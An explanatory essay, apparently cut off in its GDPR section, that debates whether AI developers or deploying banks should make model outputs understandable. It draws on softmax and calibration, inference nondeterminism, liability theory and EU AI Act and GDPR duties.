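# Who should make AI outputs understandable: the case for and against a design duty on developers

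## What a model puts out and what it takes to understand it

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from patterns in data and only partly from rules a programmer wrote. Banks use such models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, schools use them to flag pupils who may fail, and people ask them questions through chatbots. The output is a number, a label or text. The person who has to act on it often cannot tell what it means, how far to trust it or where it came from. People disagree about whether the organisation that built the model should have to make these things clear.

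In *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), the law firm Debevoise describes a typical use of AI in mortgage lending. A model scores the application and makes a recommendation, a human underwriter reads the file and agrees or disagrees, and the applicant gets a letter. The company that built the model is the developer ("provider" in EU law). The bank, which uses the model in its business, is the deployer. The underwriter, who reads the score and acts on it, is the user. The applicant, who may never see the score, is the affected person. These roles can overlap. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both developer and deployer, and someone who asks a chatbot about their own mortgage is both user and affected person.

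### From scores to probabilities

Suppose the bank's model sorts applicants into three classes: those who will repay on time, those who will fall behind and those who will default. Such a model is called a classifier. For each applicant, it computes one raw score per class, say 2, 1 and 0. These scores have no unit and can be negative.

Softmax is the function that turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total:

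p(class) = e^(score of that class) / sum of e^(score) over all classes

Here the three powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and they add up to 11.11. Dividing each power by that total gives about 67% for repaying on time, 24% for falling behind and 9% for default.

Only the differences between scores affect the percentages. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same percentages, so an underwriter can learn nothing from a raw score of 2 on its own. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to compress models. The percentages also depend on a choice by engineers, who can divide all the scores by a number, the "temperature", before applying softmax. At a temperature of 2 the chance of repaying on time drops from 67% to 51%, and at a temperature of one half it rises to 87%, although neither the ranking of the classes nor anything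 about the applicant has changed.

Softmax guarantees that the numbers are positive and add up to 100%, but not that they are calibrated, meaning that the model's stated confidence matches how often its output is right. If the bank's model is well calibrated, about nine of every hundred applicants it gives a 9% chance of default will default. Someone has to check this against real outcomes.

### From probabilities to text

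A language model, the kind behind a chatbot, does the same thing with a far longer list. Its classes are tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. At each step the model scores every token in its vocabulary, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. Llama 2, from 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens by Kadav and colleagues' count. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 201,088 and Google's Gemma 4 has 262,144, including some reserved slots. Gemma 4 therefore outputs 262,144 numbers at each step, but the user sees only the chosen token.

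"High-dimensional" means that a single output takes that many numbers to write down. A bar chart can show three classes but not a quarter of a million. Longer texts multiply the problem. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) treats all the possible answers as a tree that branches at every token, with a probability on each branch. With a vocabulary of 200,000, that tree has 40 billion paths two tokens long and about 10^53 paths ten tokens long, which is too many for anyone, including the developer, to inspect.

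Printing the probability of the whole answer underneath would not help much either. That figure is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so it shrinks as the text grows. An answer of a hundred tokens, each with a 99% chance, has a probability of only 37%, which would alarm a reader for no good reason.

"Probabilistic" means that the model produces probabilities and the software draws from them at random. With the 67%, 24% and 9% above, a draw would land on the top option about two times in three. How much repeated draws vary depends on the shape of the distribution. *Top-b* (2026) distinguishes a peaked distribution, where one token holds most of the probability, from a flat one, where many tokens share it. Repeated draws from a peaked distribution nearly always agree.

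The same request often produces different texts even when operators switch off the random draw and always take the most likely token. In September 2025 the company Thinking Machines reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that 1,000 runs of the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on one large model, with random choice off, gave 80 different texts. All the runs matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The cause was the load on the server. The number of requests that the hardware handles together affects the order in which it adds numbers, the order affects the rounding, and a tiny rounding difference can change which token is most likely when two are nearly tied.

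Thinking Machines rewrote the routines responsible and got 1,000 identical texts. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, its improved version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. An operator can therefore get repeatable outputs by accepting slower processing. Whether a bank has done so matters to an applicant who appeals and asks it to run the case again, especially if the bank uses a reasoning model, one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In such models, small rounding differences early on can grow into different chains of reasoning and change how accurate the answers are, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

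The Feynman case also shows how token probabilities can mislead. Queens is part of New York City, so both versions are true, and the split in probability between them reflects a choice of words, not doubt about the birthplace. Measuring uncertainty about the fact requires first grouping the possible texts by meaning. *A Formal Framework* allows for this step by including a judge's interpretation of the text in its definition of an outcome's probability.

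### What a single answer leaves out

A chatbot user normally sees only one of the many responses the model could have given, written in fluent prose. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) call this format a design choice that can obscure how the model works. They gave GPT-4 a puzzle about three women. Keira has a brother and is the oldest in her family, Clarissa has a brother and is the youngest in hers, and Olive is the youngest and has a sister. Who has an elder brother? The answer is Clarissa. Of ten responses, eight opened by naming Keira and two by naming Clarissa. Two of the eight later concluded that the answer was Clarissa but left the first line uncorrected. A user who received just one of the ten would probably have read a wrong answer, with no sign that the model's answers varied. GPT-4 is an old model and current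 ones make fewer mistakes on puzzles like this, but most chatbots still show one answer at a time.

Swoopes and her co-authors tested whether showing people ten answers would make them trust the system more sensibly, and found no statistically significant effect among 19 participants. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, cite the experiment as showing that single responses foster undue trust, but it doesn't support that claim. Their own study gives better evidence that some patterns in a model's output are invisible in any one answer. When they repeatedly asked a model for a short biography of an invented historical figure, most of the figures were named Elara, though each biography looks original by itself. They also found that researchers who work with these models have no agreed way to measure how much a set of texts varies. One researcher wondered whether stories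 with many different plots count as similar if they are all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido.

Most people do not realise that a chatbot's answer comes from a distribution of possible answers. Punya Mishra's *How do people think AI works?* (2026) summarises a Searchlight Institute survey in which only 28% of respondents correctly chose "guessing which words should come next" as the description of what a chatbot does. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script. Regular users did no better, at 27%. People who believe that a chatbot retrieves stored facts have little reason to ask how probable its answer was.

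That leaves the wording as the only clue to how sure the system is, and it is a poor one, because language models often phrase things overconfidently (*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, 2025). In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) give a made-up example in which a model assigns a probability of 0.46 to its answer on a multiple-choice question, a reader of its explanation puts the chance that it is right at 0.95, and the answer is wrong. In their experiments, on models that are now old, longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

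Often the bank could not show its staff the underlying probabilities even if it wanted to. In mid-2025, Microsoft's documentation listed token probabilities among the features unavailable with OpenAI's reasoning models. A spring 2026 thread on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, includes the error message programmers get when they request these probabilities, although some users there reported partial access on GPT-5.1. The model computes the probabilities at every step, but the developer decides whether anyone downstream can see them.

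### Three things a person may need to understand

The bank's underwriter, seeing "9% default", needs to know what the figure means and how certain it is, including what period it covers and whether such estimates have proved accurate in the past. The applicant wants to know why the model produced this output, in particular which facts counted against the application and whether those facts are correct. Before buying the model, the bank's managers need to know what it can and cannot do, including which borrowers' data it was trained on, how often it errs and for which borrowers.

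Someone who meets one of these needs can easily believe they have met the others. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff, 2025) gives an invented example in which a school's warning system predicts which of 1,000 students will fail a physics exam and is right about 930 of them, an accuracy of 93%. But the system catches only 30 of the 50 students who fail. It also flags 50 students who pass, so only 37.5% of its flags are correct. Predicting a pass for everybody would be 95% accurate. These figures describe the system as a whole, so a teacher could know all of them and still not know how certain the prediction is for a particular student, or what led to it.

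Inconsistent vocabulary adds to the confusion. Debevoise uses "interpretability" for whether an output is meaningful to its reader and "explainability" for whether anyone can understand the process behind it. Kieser and his co-authors use "explainability" as the umbrella term. They had to add two correcting footnotes after publication because they had attached one source's definition to the wrong word and inverted another's scheme. Anyone judging a claim that a system is "explainable" should first find out which of the three needs it refers to.

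The terms for explaining why a model produced an output are more settled. An interpretable model is one simple enough for a person to follow directly, such as a credit scorecard that adds points for steady employment, subtracts points for missed payments and rejects loan applicants below a cut-off. A post-hoc explanation is produced by a separate method after the output, for instance by changing one input at a time and recording how the score changes. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. If a refusal letter gives the applicant's debts as the reason, but smaller debts would not have changed the score, the letter is unfaithful, even if it is easy to understand. Asking a language model for its own reasons does not solve this problem. Debevoise's lawyers expect that such an account "almost certainly won't be accurate".

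### The question in dispute

Kieser and his co-authors hold that developers must make sure their systems' outputs are explainable. They urge developers to quantify the uncertainty of individual decisions, and to consider a slightly less accurate model if people can follow its results better. On this view, a score that the underwriter cannot understand is unfinished work. They also hold that teachers and students have to learn enough about AI to evaluate its decisions, and that teachers should use a system only for the tasks it was trained for.

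The opposing claim is that complexity limits what any explanation can do. Debevoise argues that a full account of every factor and its weight is often impossible, and also unnecessary, since a human loan officer could not give one either. On this view, a loan applicant can reasonably expect the main reasons. Kieser and his co-authors themselves grant part of this, writing that models with better predictions are generally harder to explain.

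Complexity is a developer's strongest defence when the question is why a model produced a particular output. It is a much weaker defence for withholding probabilities the model has already computed, or for never checking whether events given a 9% probability happen about nine times in a hundred. It still has some force there, because it is hard to put an accurate figure on the uncertainty in a page of free text. The dispute is over where complexity stops being a good defence, and how much of the work on either side of that line should fall to the bank and the underwriter.

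## The argument over who should carry the burden

People who want developers to do most of the work usually rely on some mix of five claims:

1. Developers know the system best.
2. Only developers can change it.
3. One change by the developer helps every user.
4. Developers profit from the system.
5. Developers chose an opaque model when they could have built one that people can follow.

If all five hold, making outputs understandable is part of building the product, just as making the speedometer readable is part of building a car. But some hold much more strongly than others.

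### Knowledge and control

The claim about knowledge is about half right. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study of UK and EU regulation with funding from Microsoft, describes a supply chain in which no one has all the relevant information. The company that trains a model knows its limitations and how it tends to fail, but not what customers will do with it. A bank that buys the model knows what it will use it for and the consequences of a mistake, but may never hear about weaknesses its suppliers have found. Suppliers often keep such knowledge confidential for commercial reasons. A duty to disclose would help with that, but not with risks that suppliers have not noticed or that appear only when two companies' components work together.

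The claim about control is stronger. The design researcher Don Norman argues for it in *Human Error?*, an essay about a New York ferry that hit a pier in January 2013, injuring 80 people. The captain thought the controls were in their normal docking mode, but he had switched them to another mode earlier because of a vibration and forgotten. Norman mainly blames the controls, which signalled the mode too subtly. He adds that people blame human error for over 90% of industrial accidents, and that he might believe them if the figure were 5%. An underwriter who reads "9% default" as a one-year risk, when the figure covers the whole life of the loan, is making the same kind of mistake as the captain, and whoever designs the screen can prevent it permanently.

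But the ferry's management shared the blame with its designers. Investigators found that management lacked proper safety procedures, and a similar accident had happened a few years before. A bank that gives its underwriters four minutes per file and no guidance on the score is in much the same position as the ferry's management.

Developers also have less precise control over a model than over a dial. *Responsible AI development, are explanations enough?*, an older blog post from 4TU Ethics and Technology, describes an engineer who notices that a self-driving car mistakes every stop sign for a speed sign. The easiest remedy is to retrain the entire system on new data and hope that it learns the right connection. So a developer can relabel a score or publish test results fairly easily, but may struggle to change how the model reaches its answers.

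The economic reason for redesigning a product is that the company only has to do it once. *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that guarding against user error is often efficient because it spares all the users from having to be constantly careful. If 300 banks buy the same credit model, one line on the screen stating the period covered replaces 300 separate enquiries. The post makes an exception for malice. Someone who deliberately tells a chatbot to write a fake report could avoid the harm by not asking, while the designer would have to outwit them.

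However, developers, operators, supervisory bodies, ordinary users and affected people may all need different explanations of the same model, according to *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026). For example, a line about the period covered will help every underwriter at every bank, but it won't tell a self-employed plumber why his application failed.

### Profit and the choice of an opaque model

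The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that companies often sell opaque models where simple ones would do. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Rudin compares it with a three-rule model that an algorithm derived from data from Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences, and otherwise predicts no arrest. The two models had similar error rates on the Florida data.

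The long COMPAS form also does harm by making data-entry errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is, so judges must combine that with the score themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know the score leaves this out, which anyone could quickly see in a published model.

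Complexity does not justify keeping COMPAS secret. Experts designed the model by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company published it. Rudin sees a commercial motive for the secrecy, since a company has no obvious way to make money from three rules that anyone can copy. She describes a "conflict of responsibility" in which the company earns money from the predictions, while a prisoner may serve extra years because of a wrong one.

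Rudin shows that a company has little incentive to simplify its model if it can charge for complexity and pays nothing for misunderstandings. Profit alone does not single out the developer, because the bank also profits from its credit model.

Her evidence comes mostly from tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age or past offences. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and her team gained more by reading the models and correcting the data. She says she has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, and suggests that simple models might replace opaque ones in credit scoring. But a short list of rules cannot summarise a stack of payslips. A lender could use a language model for the summary and a scorecard for the decision. Whoever builds the lending product makes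 that choice, and the company that trained the language model may know nothing about it.

Simple models take effort to build. Rudin looks for the model that minimises this total:

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

λ (lambda) is the penalty for each extra rule. At λ = 0.01, the search keeps a rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Such searches can be extremely hard to compute, but the one that produced the three rules took less than a minute.

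Rudin suggests two possible laws. One would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The other, milder law would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task. The milder law seems easier to defend because it bans nothing, forces the company to try an interpretable model, and gives the bank's managers an accuracy figure to consider before they buy.

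### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) argues that economic efficiency favours putting the cost of an accident on the party that can avoid the harm most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider". That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, describe how a court in Venice applied this principle in 2003. A schoolgirl had fallen against the glass wall of a gym during a lesson. The court put the cost on the education authorities because they were best placed to control the risk and invest in precautions, while the girl could have protected herself only by giving up the class. A loan applicant is in a similar position, because she can avoid the risk of an underwriter misreading her score only by not applying.

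Under the ordinary law of negligence, a court asks whether the defendant should have taken a precaution. Under the usual formula, from the American judge Learned Hand, the defendant should have taken it if B < PL, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss. If an unlabelled score causes one wrongful refusal per 1,000 applications, and each refusal costs $3,000, the expected harm over 100,000 applications is $300,000, so a $20,000 redesign is plainly worth it. Courts rarely have such figures. Calabresi's approach is appealing because the court can skip the calculation and ask only who was in the best position to make it and, in a phrase that Pardolesi and Tassone quote, "to act on that decision once it is made".

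Under this principle, the developer should label the score, and the bank should check whether it is well calibrated for its borrowers, because the bank knows who repaid. The principle therefore supports a duty on developers for only some tasks.

Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, objects that courts applying the principle to AI tend to pick the most visible person at the scene, such as the loan officer or the physician, who has no real control over the system. Segal would put liability on the "best algorithmic risk governor", the party that controls the training data, model architecture and monitoring and can see risks across the whole population. The disagreement is smaller than the title suggests, because a loan officer who cannot inspect or alter the model cannot act on any comparison of costs, and so already fails the test that the Venice schoolgirl failed. Segal also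 builds on a later paper by Calabresi.

The principle falls short of a design duty because it settles only who pays, and a company may find it cheaper to compensate people than to make its outputs understandable. A law requiring understandable outputs would remove that choice. Calabresi and Melamed call this kind of intervention "collective fiat" and warn that officials then need to know an activity's benefits as well as its costs, which are difficult and expensive to determine. They also accept that efficiency is only one reason for choosing a rule, alongside the distribution of wealth and other considerations of justice. An applicant may have a fair claim to know why the bank refused her even if the refusal was correct and an explanation would save nobody any money.

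### What the bank and its staff can do

Those who would put more of the burden on deployers argue first that the bank knows its own customers. It knows that an applicant has just come back from parental leave, or that half the town works at a factory about to close. It is also the organisation the applicant can phone. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) treats explaining as an organisational task, which takes staff time and someone to pass the explanation on to the people affected, neither of which a developer can supply.

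The intermediary still needs an explanation to pass on. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workplace AI, describes employees who have to justify decisions that a system made, and calls them "explainers-of-record". One said of customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." These workers needed explanations they could repeat to a customer, which a product designed to inform only the worker doesn't provide.

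Making the deployer liable may not help either. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) uses a theoretical model to examine who should pay when an AI system's false statements cause harm. It finds that liability for the operator can be desirable only if it leads the operator to monitor the system, and that the best arrangement may change as the technology develops. Without monitoring, a bank could satisfy the law by paying occasional compensation while its underwriters accept every recommendation on their screens, and nobody would be protected.

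Another proposal, which Kieser and colleagues support, is to train users to interpret AI recommendations and challenge possible biases. But even a trained teacher can't tell which of an exam warning system's predictions are doubtful unless the developer built the system to show it.

Training doesn't help the applicant, who gets none, and it has limits even among professionals. Norman mentions the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground off Cape Cod because its navigation system was estimating the ship's position instead of using satellite signals. The highly trained crew didn't notice. Jessica Newman, in Brookings' *Explainability won’t save AI*, adds that users shouldn't have to work out whether a system's process is good enough, or force changes when it isn't. She would give more of that work to independent auditors.

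Explanations can also leave the user worse off. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations can make people more confident without making the answers more accurate. If an underwriter reads a fluent explanation and clicks "agree", the developer can blame the underwriter on the grounds that an informed human approved the decision. Brookings warns that incomplete explanations can widen the gap in power between the people who make AI systems and the people affected by them.

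This objection is good against persuasive prose but much weaker against an error rate or a warning that the model's training data included few applicants like this one, because such information gives the underwriter grounds to disagree. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* sensibly requires an explanation to contain enough for someone to check it and to object. The paper also calls for users to have the authority to reject or change a recommendation. Without that authority, a better explanation only increases the underwriter's responsibility for a decision they cannot change.

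### What a developer cannot foresee, reveal or do

Unlike the maker of a credit score, the maker of a general-purpose model can argue in its defence that it cannot list everything its customers will do with its product. In a law review article on such models, Ketan Ramakrishnan notes that they work across commercial, social, military and political life. He defends negligence, with qualifications, as the legal standard for their developers. Negligence depends heavily on what a careful company would have foreseen.

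Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who proposes that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is transparent or explainable. If he is right, a developer that releases an opaque model makes it harder to prove that it should have foreseen the model's errors. A developer can also provide much of what a bank needs without knowing about the bank. It can test how often the model misreads a table of figures, or how well calibrated it is on standard questions, without knowing anything about mortgages.

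Trade secrets are a more awkward problem. Brookings acknowledges that explanations can reveal private information in the training data and make a proprietary model easier to copy. Some developers fear that applicants will game a published score. Rudin answers that a score people can game is probably badly designed, because people should have to become better credit risks to raise their credit scores. She also suggests paying developers a lump sum for interpretable models that then become public, although she doesn't say who would pay for a bank's model.

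The strength of the secrecy defence depends on what someone is asking for. A developer can disclose the period a score covers, or the error rate for self-employed applicants, without revealing anything of value. But a faithful account of how the model weighs its inputs might reveal enough for a competitor to copy the product.

Another objection is that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. Debevoise compares a language model to the immune system. A patient can learn that she was run down and caught a virus at a party, and a doctor can treat her, although no one could trace every cell involved. The comparison is partly fair, and it limits how much explanation anyone can demand. But it doesn't shift the duty to others, such as a bank using the model, since the bank can't give an explanation that the developer finds impossible. Nor does it show that the developer must sell the model for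 uses that require such an explanation. Brookings suggests that some high-stakes decisions may be better made without deep learning, the technique behind most opaque models.

### The double-standard objection

Some critics think machines are held to a higher standard than human experts in this debate. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) support a right to an explanation but object to the demand to see a model's inner workings, because nobody demands this of a judge or a loan officer. People are often wrong about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. A loan officer may warm to a well-dressed applicant within seconds and later cite his income. A judge may decide which outcome is fair and then look for a precedent to support it.

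People accept short, practical reasons from each other. If Mary says she stayed in on Saturday because she is saving for a house, nobody asks how her neurons produced that decision. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of AI decisions should aim for the same level. They worry that stricter rules will keep useful systems out of the fields that have most to gain.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill replies that human and machine opacity carry different risks, even if machines are as transparent as people. Human minds are hard to see into, but they are much alike and change slowly, and people have long experience of how they go wrong. AI systems change fast and differ from one another in their data and goals. Hill fears that they will discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect.

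He offers no measurements, but Rudin describes a case that supports him. Researchers found that a neural network for reading X-rays was using the word "portable" on the images, which refers to the type of machine, not the patient's anatomy. A radiologist would hardly diagnose anyone that way, so a hospital used to checking radiologists might never look for this error.

The objection also depends on the machine being better at the job. An article from the British Psychological Society reports that a research team concluded that holding inscrutable "yet more accurate" algorithms to high transparency standards may harm social welfare. The article's writer stresses the condition about accuracy. COMPAS would not meet that condition if Rudin is right that three rules do as well.

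Holding AI models and people to the same standard would still leave developers with a lot to do. A bank can look up how an experienced loan officer's past decisions turned out, but it has no such record for a newly bought model unless the developer supplies one. Zerilli and colleagues have a good case against requiring a complete explanation of a model's internals, but it doesn't exempt developers from showing how often the model is right.

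### Dividing the duty

Many of these writers end up somewhere near a divided duty: developers supply usable outputs and the evidence behind them, and deployers fit both to the case. Reed and colleagues would allocate responsibility by each company's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, while keeping the regulated firm, here the bank, as the party primarily responsible. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes a document for the handover. The card would help a deployer interpret explanations of individual decisions, and would also state the limits of those explanations. For a mortgage model, the division might look like this:

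| What people need | From the developer | From the bank |
|---|---|---|
| What the score means and how certain it is | The event and period it covers, with test results | A check against its own borrowers' repayments |
| Why this applicant got this score | The main factors, and how far to trust that account | A letter she can act on and a person who can answer her |
| What the model can and cannot do | Its training data, error rates and known weaknesses | A decision about which loans to use it for |

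The table describes a system with a single developer. Suppose instead that a software company builds a lending assistant on a general-purpose language model rented from a large AI company. The assistant reads an applicant's payslips and bank statements and outputs: "Recommend decline. Income unstable. Confidence: high." Reed and colleagues would call the software company the deployer and the bank the user, but here both the AI company and the software company count as developers.

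It is unclear who has to make sure that "high" means anything. The AI company can test its model on general questions but has no loan records. The software company put the word on the screen, perhaps without access to the probabilities behind it. The bank will know in a few years which of its borrowers defaulted. But even if all three shared their information, they would not know whether the people the bank turned away would have repaid, and those are the cases in which the assistant recommended a refusal.

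Updates create another gap. If the AI company replaces its model with a newer version, the assistant may start calling seasonal workers "unstable" after passing them a month earlier. Somebody should rerun the tests after every change, but the AI company may not know that anyone uses its model for lending, and the bank may not know that the model has changed.

The applicant asks what was unstable about her income. The bank's employee can see the payslips but not what led to the system's recommendation. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* describes what is likely to follow, with the provider blaming the way the customer deployed the system, the organisation blaming technical complexity, and the user claiming to have merely followed the recommendation. The UK financial regulator's 2026 Mills Review, which Reed and colleagues quote, warns that regulators may be unable to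 identify who is in fact responsible for an AI-mediated decision.

Economic theory gives little reason to expect the companies to sort this out on their own. In *Least-Cost Avoidance*, Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa study accidents that either of two parties could prevent when neither knows whose precautions are cheaper. Because care by one party lowers the chance of liability for both, both take too little care. The software company and the bank could easily do the same, each hoping that the other has tested the word "high".

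*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends naming an owner for every task before the system goes live. Its list covers model design, data, validation, approval, operation, audit, incidents, redress for users and notifying the regulator. It has no separate entry for explaining outputs, so a lender that adopts the list should add one, and another for retesting after updates.

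Where nobody can tell who could avoid the harm most cheaply, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost on whoever can most easily induce the right party to act. In theory that is the software company, which has contracts with both the model's maker and the bank. But Reed and colleagues point out that firms in the middle of the chain are often smaller and less technically capable than the model's maker, so the software company may have little leverage over its supplier. A large bank has more leverage, because it can refuse to buy an assistant whose confidence ratings nobody has tested, or insist that the software company remove the ratings from the screen.

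## What laws and technical standards require, and of whom

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general law requiring AI outputs to be understandable. Both have narrower rules for particular kinds of decisions or products, and most put the duty to explain on the organisation that deals with the affected person. Few bind developers, and the strictest of those does not apply until December 2027.

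| Rule | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Developer | Deployer | Output the deployer can interpret, instructions, means of oversight | 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Affected person | On request, the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, though its reach is in doubt |
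| GDPR, Article 15 | Organisation in control of the data | Person the data is about | On request, how it used the data to reach the result | May 2018 |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Lender | Borrower | On request, an explanation of the credit assessment | 20 November 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer, including software developers | Injured person | Compensation, and evidence if a court orders it | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
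| US Regulation B | Lender | Applicant | The specific main reasons for a refusal | Long in force |
| US rules on medical decision software | Developer | Doctor | A basis the doctor can review, as the price of avoiding device regulation | December 2016 |

### What the AI Act asks of developers

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI, adopted in 2024. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text, includes Annex III, which lists high-risk uses such as assessing people's creditworthiness, filtering job applications, evaluating what students have learned and prioritising emergency patients. The mortgage model is high-risk because it assesses creditworthiness.

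The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A bank that hires a contractor to build its scoring model and runs it under the bank's name is both a provider and a deployer. If a software company builds a lending assistant on a language model rented from an AI company, the software company is the provider of the assistant, and the AI company has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model.

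Article 13 is the nearest thing in EU law to the design duty this debate is about. Providers must design high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it ...". They must also supply instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear. At a minimum, the instructions have to cover:

- the system's intended purpose
- its tested accuracy, the metrics used and anything known to affect them
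- foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people
- where applicable, information that helps the deployer interpret the output
- any changes to the system that the provider has planned in advance
- the measures for human oversight

An assessor can check most of this list from the documents. Judging whether the content is good enough is harder, because the Act gives no measure of "sufficiently transparent". A developer could state that its model is 93% accurate and say nothing about whether its probabilities are calibrated, since Article 13 does not mention calibration. The duty to help deployers interpret the output should still rule out a "9% default" with no time period.

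The wording on explanations is weaker still. Where applicable, the instructions must describe the system's technical capabilities "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output". A developer whose system has an explanation feature must describe it, but this clause doesn't clearly require anyone to build one. The broader design duty might require one if deployers can't interpret the output any other way.

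Article 14 requires developers to build the system so that the people who supervise it can, as appropriate and proportionate, understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, notice their own tendency to over-rely on it, override it and stop it. The developer either builds the necessary measures into the product, where technically feasible, or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out. A screen that lets an underwriter agree with the system in one click but requires a three-page form to disagree would be hard to reconcile with this article.

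The developer must also keep a technical file for the authorities for ten years, including an assessment of the technical measures needed to help deployers interpret the output. This is probably the most useful document for an inspector, because it should show whether anyone at the company thought about the underwriter before the product went on sale. Neither deployers nor applicants have a general right to see the file.

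Some people would rather train users than redesign products, but the law has recently relaxed its training requirements. Article 4 of the EU AI Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support its development, and they are explicitly not required to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

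### Article 86 and the new dates

The applicant's right to an explanation comes from Article 86, not Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 lets people affected by a decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The consumer federation BEUC lobbied for the article. Its paper *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the explanations must allow people to challenge the decision effectively.

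A bank could comply with Article 86 by explaining how the underwriter used the score and which facts in the file mattered most, without describing the model's internals. But it needs to know which facts those were, and it may depend on the developer for that.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed parts of the AI Act because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. The rules for Annex III uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Act's general starting date did not change, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

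On its face, the right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows. But the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed sections.

A second obstacle is Article 111. Under its amended wording, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. "Operators" includes deployers, so, read literally, a bank that refuses someone today using a model it bought last year has a good argument that it owes her no explanation under Article 86. She could reply that lawmakers postponed other provisions by name but not Article 86. Until a court decides, a cautious bank should answer such requests,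 especially as it may owe an explanation under another law.

Article 111 will also exempt some systems from Article 13 long after 2027. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, one lawfully marketed unit is enough to exempt later units, as long as the design stays the same. A developer that sells a single copy of a credit model in November 2027 can therefore keep selling that model without meeting Article 13. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. Systems for private banks have no such deadline, so banks should ask for Article 13 information in their contracts.

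Developers of products built on language models will find it harder to rely on this exemption because those models change often. Replacing the model inside a lending assistant could alter the assistant's recommendations while leaving its interface unchanged. That looks like a significant change to the design, although a developer could argue that "design" means the product around the model.

### The €10 phone contract

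The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 15 gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data, must provide this information. Lawyers argued for years over whether this was a right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) answered the question in February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract.

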